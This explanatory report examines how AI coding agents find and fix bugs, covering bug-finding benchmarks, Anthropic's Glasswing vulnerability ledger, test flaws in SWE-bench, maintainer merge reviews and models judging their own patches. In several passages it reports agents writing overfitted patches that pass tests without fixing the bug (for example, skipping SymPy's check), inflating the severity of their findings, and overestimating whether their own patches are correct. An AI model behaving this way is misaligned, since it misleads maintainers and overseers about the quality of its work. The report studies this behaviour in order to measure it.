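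Sol had the same difficulty in the runs without help. In this slightly larger set of bugs, it read at least one of the files that needed changing for 38.5 percent and edited one for 21.5 percent, but fixed only 5.0 percent. Even when it edited every file that the developers had changed for a bug, it fixed the bug only a quarter of the time. In the other cases, it was probably often working on something else in the same file.

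### Repairs that the same agent undoes

An agent that changes hundreds of lines in one run can break its own earlier repairs. Lieret and colleagues tested the patches of four models after every 20 actions, over 400 runs in all. In 42 runs, changes to the patch broke at least one working repair, for a total of 93 broken repairs. Agents later restored many of these, but 28 were missing from the final patches, and 19 runs ended with fewer bugs fixed than at their best point.

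A single mistake can undo several repairs, because no bug counts as fixed while one of the project's old tests is failing. The four models finished with 444 repairs in total, and the 28 they lost would have added only about 6 percent. Agents also did a lot of unproductive work late in their runs. In runs that fixed at least one bug, the median share of actions taken after the last gain in repairs was between 25 and 38 percent, depending on the model.

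Starting over fixed somewhat more bugs than continuing from an earlier patch. On the five projects with the most bugs, one run of Luna at its highest reasoning setting fixed 1.6 percent of them. Ten runs, each continuing from the previous run's patch, fixed 3.5 percent. Ten independent runs together fixed 4.1 percent, but someone would still have to merge the ten patches into one.

### Reporting bugs without fixing them

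SWE-sweep combines finding a bug with fixing it. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured only bug finding. They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and went through every change developers made over the next 18 months. With help from language models, they extracted 2,457 bugs that already existed at the start and that developers later fixed. An agent gets the old version of a project and writes bug reports, and another model decides whether the same fix would resolve both a report and a known bug. This matching was nearly always correct on pairs that experts had labelled.

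At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,285 reports and found 512 of the 2,457 known bugs, a recall of 20.8 percent. Its precision, the share of its reports that matched a known bug, was only 6.7 percent.

| Model and reasoning effort | Recall | Precision | Reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |
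| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8,372 | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | 6.5% | 2,027 | $8 |

Models with higher recall got it mainly by writing more reports. Across the configurations, recall and the number of reports had a correlation of 0.94, while precision hardly moved. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to extra high tripled its recall and left its precision about the same. (Paina and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on only five of the projects, where it did about as well as Sol at medium effort.)

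These results required dividing up the work. When Claude Sonnet 5 audited each project in a single session, it wrote 86 reports across all 20 projects and found 0.6 percent of the bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore split the projects into 740 groups of files and gave each group its own session, with a description of the project and extracts from related code. Sonnet then found 7.9 percent of the bugs, but its precision fell from 17.4 to 5.8 percent. The agents in SWE-sweep worked through each project in one session, so they might also do better if the work were divided.

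### Real bugs that nobody fixes

Most of the reports that match no known bug describe real bugs, so a precision of 8 percent doesn't mean that 92 percent of the reports are false alarms. Paina and colleagues drew 100 reports from each of nine models and had a panel of other models try to demonstrate each bug on realistic input. The panel confirmed 96 percent of the reports that matched a known bug and 84 percent of those that didn't, or about 85 percent overall. Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 had lower confirmation rates of 64 to 73 percent.

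The 85 percent figure may be somewhat high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, confirming 103, rejecting 34 and remaining unsure about 43. Excluding the unsure cases, the researcher confirmed 75 percent. The panel confirmed nine reports that the researcher rejected, and rejected none that the researcher confirmed.

Even a perfect bug finder would have low precision on this benchmark, because developers keep fixing old bugs after the 18 months end. To estimate how many, Paina and colleagues fitted curves to the pace of the fixes. They measured time in bug-fixing commits, since projects have busy and quiet months. If F(x) is the share of a project's old bugs that developers have fixed after x such commits, and they fixed k bugs in the first N commits, then after H commits they should have fixed

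k × F(H) / F(N).

In a hypothetical project, developers fixed 50 of the old bugs over 200 bug-fixing commits in the 18 months. At that pace, five years would bring about 667 commits. Under the simplest curve, each remaining bug has the same chance of being fixed at every commit, which gives F(200) = 0.20 and F(667) = 0.53. The estimate is 50 × 0.53 / 0.20, or about 131 bugs. A perfect finder that reported exactly those 131 would match 50 known bugs, a precision of 38 percent.

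Across all the projects, the estimates range from about 5,200 bugs fixed within five years to 9,400 within ten. Precision could therefore reach at most 47 percent on the first figure and 26 percent on the second. The best-fitting curve implies almost 750,000 bugs if developers kept fixing them forever, which mainly shows that 18 months of data is too little to determine the total. Still, even the 26 percent limit is more than three times the best precision that any model reached on the full benchmark.

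By the same estimate, developers would fix 21 to 27 percent of the bugs in the agents' reports within ten years. More than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years.

### Which bugs agents notice

Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs by cause into 33 types. The table shows six of the types with large differences between what developers fixed and what agents reported.

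| Type of bug | Developers' fixes | Agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| No code for one supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Entry missing from a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declared in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Boundary value not handled, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Faulty regular expression | 1.9% | 4.7% |

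A reader can see a wrong comparison in the line that contains it, but can notice a missing table entry only by knowing what the table should contain. AlphaRepair fixed a bug of this kind, a list of HTML tags that lacked `script`, once it had the location. Users run into such gaps because they need the missing feature. Developers also fixed more bugs that appear only on a particular platform or software version (10.8 percent against 4.7 for agents) and more that a person has to see on the screen (3.8 percent against 0.7). The agents mostly read code and didn't use the software as its users do.

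Developers may leave an important bug unfixed because they don't know about it. Paina and colleagues argue that if developers only lacked time, the unfixed bugs would be of the same types as the fixed ones. This rules out a shortage of time as the only cause, but the developers may still have been unaware of the bugs. Developers hear about the bugs that users notice, and a subtle arithmetic error can return slightly wrong answers for years without anyone complaining. A better test would be to send the agents' reports to the developers and count how many of the bugs they fix.

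Agents' findings overlap far more with each other than with developers' fixes. Within a typical bug type, one run of Luna overlapped with another 6.3 times as much as with the developers' fixes. The overlap extends to other models, as another model had an 87 percent chance of finding a known bug if all nine Luna runs found it and a 5 percent chance if none did.

One reason is that the models all looked for faults by reading the same groups of files and the same project descriptions, so every model could see a fault that was obvious from the code. Their training on much the same public code probably also contributes, although the experiment doesn't test this.

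The agreement covers a core of obvious bugs, but many other reports vary from run to run. On average, only 57 percent of the reports from one Luna run also appeared in another given run. Because of this variation, repeated runs can be used to raise either recall or precision. Five runs of Muse Spark together found 26.7 percent of the known bugs, more than any single run of any model. Keeping only the reports that all ten Luna runs produced raised precision from 7.0 to 10.5 percent.

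Some bugs in SWE-sweep were also much easier for every model, even though 159 of the 271 bugs that its four main models fixed were fixed by only one of them. All four fixed the same eight bugs, and their success rates were so low that four models picking bugs at random would almost never all choose the same one.

### Security flaws come with their own oracle

A program that reads memory outside an array or lets an attacker run commands is wrong, whatever it was meant to do. A crash or a working attack can therefore serve as the oracle. Few ordinary bugs are this clear. In SWE-sweep, only two bugs were purely failures of this kind: two tasks interfering with each other in go-git, and a read outside a table in the image library OpenCV. None of the four models fixed either bug.

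A crash reveals a bug only once someone has found the input that causes it. SWE-sweep also contained 225 bugs that had repository evidence as well as a crash or similar failure. Of these, 4.0 percent were fixed by at least one of the four models, compared with 6.3 percent of the bugs with repository evidence alone. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the crashes made those bugs easier to fix.

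Models score much higher on security benchmarks, partly because the task is different. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, and the model must produce an input that crashes the original program but not the corrected version. This is closer to SWE-sweep with the issue texts, where Sol scored 75.3 percent, than to a search for unknown bugs.

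In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on the model. On an index of about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build attacks, it was about seven months ahead of the trend. It is less clear whether it was also much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but the programme included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing.

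The data transfer tool curl was a harder test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. A model that can build a working attack can use it to check a suspected bug before a person has to.

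### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Project Glasswing also comes closest to an experiment in sending agents' reports to developers. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports how the security company VulnCheck broke these down.

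| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent, not counting duplicates and withdrawals. The backlog is also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained 4,613 entries between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

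The ledger probably understates the fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that projects have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12 percent of the 5,087 reports the dashboard lists as sent. Many of the reports are also only weeks old. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone of its analysis.

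Humans have not checked most of the findings. By October, Anthropic had reviewed by hand about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws it had found, and it describes human review as the bottleneck. It has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all findings. Its dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2 percent, but Cornelißen notes that this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed. The rate also counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

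The curl project fared much worse with unfiltered reports. Anthropic sent it 45, and of the 34 published by early November, the maintainers had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine awaiting assessment. Some of the 19 may still be ordinary bugs. Whether a fault is a vulnerability depends on who can trigger it and what the program promises to protect against, and the maintainers know this better than a model reading the code. Maintainers also disagree with models about severity. In an evaluation that Cornelißen cites by way of VulnCheck, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

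A much smaller effort had better results by checking flaws before reporting them. Cornelißen's own scanning service reported 120 flaws, each with a reproducible demonstration, to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the flaws.

Automatic fixes have not cleared the backlog either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found that two strong models seldom fully repaired six known security flaws. Maintainers have begun to limit what they accept. Since 26 October 2026, curl has taken reports of low and medium severity only as public issues because so many were arriving.

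## When a patch passes the tests, is it right?

A maintainer can quickly check whether a model's patch passes the tests, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Suppose the faulty `increment` method, which subtracts one from `bar` when it should add one, has a single test that sets `bar` to 5 and expects 6. The table shows what four patches return.

| New body of `increment` | `bar` = 5 | `bar` = 0 | `bar` = −3 |
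|---|---|---|---|
| `return bar+1;` | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| `return 6;` | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| `if (bar == 5) return 6; return bar-1;` | 6 | −1 | −4 |
| `return Math.abs(bar)+1;` | 6 | 1 | 4 |

All four patches are plausible, but only the first is correct. The others are overfitted, meaning they fit the tests but not the behaviour the tests were supposed to check. The patch with the `if` keeps the bug and makes an exception for the one tested input. A second test with `bar` set to 0 would catch two of the wrong patches, but only a test with a negative number would catch the one that uses `Math.abs`.

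An agent working on SWE-bench can't see the hidden tests, so it can't write special cases for them, but it can still overfit to the example in the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SymPy. A user had switched off automatic evaluation and tried to create the point (1, 2), and SymPy raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The error arose because, with evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true, whatever the number.

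The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. An agent called CodeStory made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error, but SymPy would then also accept points whose coordinates really are imaginary. The patch passed because no hidden test included such a point.

### Catching the wrong patches

The easiest remedy is to run all of a project's existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed as part of the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project on the plausible patches of three agents, 7.8 percent of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

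They then used a tool called PatchDiff to look for wrong patches that pass all the developers' tests. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the gold patch and the code around them, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The tool found such a test for 29.6 percent of the plausible patches.

A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't always wrong, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and were certain that 22 were wrong. Nearly half of the 77 were similar to the developers' code but differed in some detail, and about a quarter changed more behaviour than the developers had. From this sample, they estimate that 11 percent of all plausible patches were wrong and that these patches inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points.

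*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the tests for the whole benchmark in two stages. First, a language model writes extra tests from the issue and the gold patch, adding more until the tests run the lines that the patch affects. Then a model writes patches that are meant to be wrong but still pass the tests, and writes new tests to reject them. Three models vote on whether each of these patches behaves the same as the gold patch. If an equivalent patch fails a test, a model loosens that test.

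The method produced stronger tests for half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place.

One group of rejected patches changes how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The issue asked for the password to go into an environment variable, which must be text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. Patches from 25 agents left out the conversion. They passed the original test, which used only the password `secret`, but failed the new tests, which also try a number. Passwords are normally text, and the issue didn't mention numbers. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on whether Django is meant to accept numeric passwords, and only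 the developers' patch suggests that it is.

Cases like this may be one reason why the estimate from Yu and colleagues is almost twice as high as the one from Wang and colleagues. Yu and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the gold patch passes, while Wang and colleagues counted only patches that a person was sure were wrong. The two studies also examined different agents.

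### Right patches that fail

Tests can also reject patches that solve the problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked every flaw they reported.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
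| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its companion program, pyreverse, draws diagrams of classes, and a user opened an issue asking for it to read type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. An agent could solve the problem with a function called something else and still fail, because the import would fail before any test ran.

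An example of a wide test involves SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which solves xⁿ = a (mod p). For a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, one solution is x = 0, because 289 is a multiple of 17, but the function left it out. The developers fixed this and two other issues in a single change, which also made the function work when p is not prime. The benchmark's description covers only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often fixed the missing zero but failed on the other two issues.

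Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark as flawed. The 82 problems make up 16 percent of the 500. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4 percent comes from a group that is bound to have a higher share of flawed tests than the rest.

SWE-bench Pro has the same kinds of flaw. In a later audit, OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher. Most of the flaws cause good patches to be rejected, because of strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. Others let incomplete patches pass. The engineers gave weak tests as the most common flaw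 in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents found them in 4.1 percent.

### Do the graders misjudge a third of attempts?

Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, measured how often SWE-bench Pro's tests misclassify patches. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5 percent of the time and rejected right ones 24 percent of the time. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE's checks were 0.3 and 1.1 percent.

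The two rates add up to about a third, but that sum is the overall error rate only if both are shares of all attempts. If 24 percent is the share of right patches that fail and 8.5 percent is the share of wrong patches that pass, the overall error rate lies between the two. With equal numbers of right and wrong patches, it would be 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 8.5, or about 16 percent. The wording on Datacurve's site fits either reading.

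Datacurve also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting a competing benchmark, and the language model it used as a judge could make mistakes too. Still, OpenAI, which had its own reasons to look for flaws, ran a separate audit and also found many tasks whose tests reject good patches.

### What maintainers would merge

Passing a correct set of tests would still not be enough for most projects. Maintainers also care whether a patch breaks something else and whether other people can read it. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all but 31 had passed the hidden tests. The reviewers weren't told who or what had written each patch.

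METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches as a control. All had been merged into the real projects, yet the reviewers accepted only 68 percent. Some rejections may reflect standards that have changed since, or differences in taste between maintainers. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68 percent. If reviewers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 percent.

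Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points below their scores on the hidden tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68 percent rate comes from 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error margins leave out.

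The reviewers rejected patches that didn't fix the reported problem, that broke other code, or that were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that reviewers would merge hardly rose, but a much larger share of the rejected patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker there than Anthropic's models.

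METR helped the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and telling reviewers to overlook missing tests. But each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do. Its finding that merge rates rise more slowly than test scores is weaker, and disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best when released.

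METR also had reviewers look at the 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the hidden tests. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result differs from that of OpenAI's audit because the two looked at different failures. Older models fail many problems because their patches are wrong, whereas a strong model's remaining failures are concentrated on the problems with bad tests.

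In Meta's deployment, too, engineers merged fewer than a third of the fixes they reviewed, although each one had made its failing test pass.

### Grading a patch the way a maintainer would

METR needed paid reviewers for every patch, which is too slow for testing each new model. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, tried to turn maintainers' judgement into automatic checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

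Each task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and the rest are signs of quality. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. The table illustrates this for the Django username bug, with invented criteria and weights.

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
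|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both username classes reject a trailing newline | yes | 4 | met | missed |
| The project's existing tests pass | yes | 2 | met | met |
| The agent added a test that fails on the old code | no | 2 | missed | met |
| The change follows the project's style | no | 2 | met | met |
| Score | | | 80% | 0% |

Patch B is neater and comes with a test, but it leaves the bug in one of the two classes. Because a passing patch can lose points, a model's average score is usually somewhat lower than the share of tasks it passes.

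Several of the checks address faults described earlier in this section. A language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that they don't reject a good patch over a name, as in the Pylint case. A scope check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A third check runs the agent's own tests on the original buggy code, where they must fail. Language models grade qualities that ordinary tests can't measure, such as readability. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a wrong patch, as a lazy programmer might, then writes an alternative correct patch to see whether the criteria reject it.

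One task, in a C++ tool for JSON schemas, asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` to replace all direct printing of warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines straight to the error output, as the old code had done. The screen output is the same, but if somebody later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, the rest of the warning will still go to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 failed. No test of the program's present behaviour could have caught the problem, and a more relaxed maintainer might have merged the patch.

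Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method and makes the tasks larger. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines. The benchmark also has 43 percent more blockers, and more of them test thoroughness, which means doing what the request implies as well as what it states. One kind of thoroughness criterion applies when the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code. The Django username bug, which affects two classes, is a small example.

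In 80 percent of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix that the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits repeatedly found edge cases that the merged code missed. One merged fix contained a security vulnerability. On this evidence, the gold patch is an imperfect oracle, which also affects studies that judged agents' patches by comparing them with it.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
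|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The five models were within about 10 points of each other on the old version and are 28 points apart on the new one. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode, the highest in its comparison. An earlier Fable model scored 95.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, though the FrontierCode tasks are also larger and include more than bug fixes.

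Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. It claims an 81 percent lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, but it made that measurement itself. The criteria also reflect the judgement of the people who wrote each task. Since METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged, a different maintainer would probably have chosen somewhat different blockers.

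### Can models judge their own patches?

If a model could tell which of its patches were right, people would need to review only the doubtful ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks to test whether models can do this. After an agent had written a patch, a separate agent running the same model read the patch and the project and estimated the chance that the patch was right, without being able to run any code. In other versions, the second agent made its estimate before any patch existed, or was told to look for bugs first.

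| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC, before any patch existed | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC, after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and they could barely tell good patches from bad ones (an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Their estimates were slightly better before they had seen a patch. With 100 tasks the difference could be chance, but it went the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy patch makes its reader more confident. On one task in the web browser qutebrowser, an agent that had not seen a patch estimated a 45 percent chance of success because it was unsure of the name of a Chromium setting.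 Another agent estimated 82 percent after reading a plausible patch, which failed.

SWE-bench Pro's faulty tests can explain only part of the gap between the models' estimates and their measured success rates. On the reading of Datacurve's figures most favorable to the models, 24 percent of all attempts are right but rejected and 8.5 percent are wrong but accepted. The true success rates would then be 15.5 points higher than measured, at about 51, 38 and 43 percent, which is still 18 to 39 points below the models' estimates.

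Asking the models to look for bugs made them less overconfident. Among patches that failed, the share given a 70 percent or higher chance of success fell from 72 to 45 percent. One failed patch was supposed to make Open Library, a book catalogue, return an extra identifier. An ordinary reviewer thought the one-line addition was sensible and gave it an 85 percent chance. A reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25 percent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches alike, which a simple correction to its numbers could have done. Looking for bugs also cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

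These reviewers could not run the code, and an agent that can write and run a test should judge patches better. But if the same model writes both the patch and the test, the test may reflect the same misunderstanding. The language model that filtered patches at Meta also judged them poorly.

The setting in which a model reviews its work also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models separated right SWE-bench patches from wrong ones less well when they rated a patch in the same reply that produced it (an AUC of 0.89) than when they saw it in a new conversation (0.99). Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and got much lower figures, so these results are weak evidence of how well self-review works on large changes.

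Stated confidence can still help rank patches. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that three ways of asking agents for their confidence all gave inflated scores. The scores were useful for ranking, but reading them as probabilities would require recalibrating them against real results.

A model's hidden states may be a better guide to whether it succeeded than the probabilities of the words it writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared predictors of success for agents running a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Python tasks, a predictor that used hidden states reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for one that used word probabilities. On database queries, the figures were 0.84 and 0.62. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have. Even at 0.71, the predictor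 would rank a failed attempt above a successful one about three times in ten.
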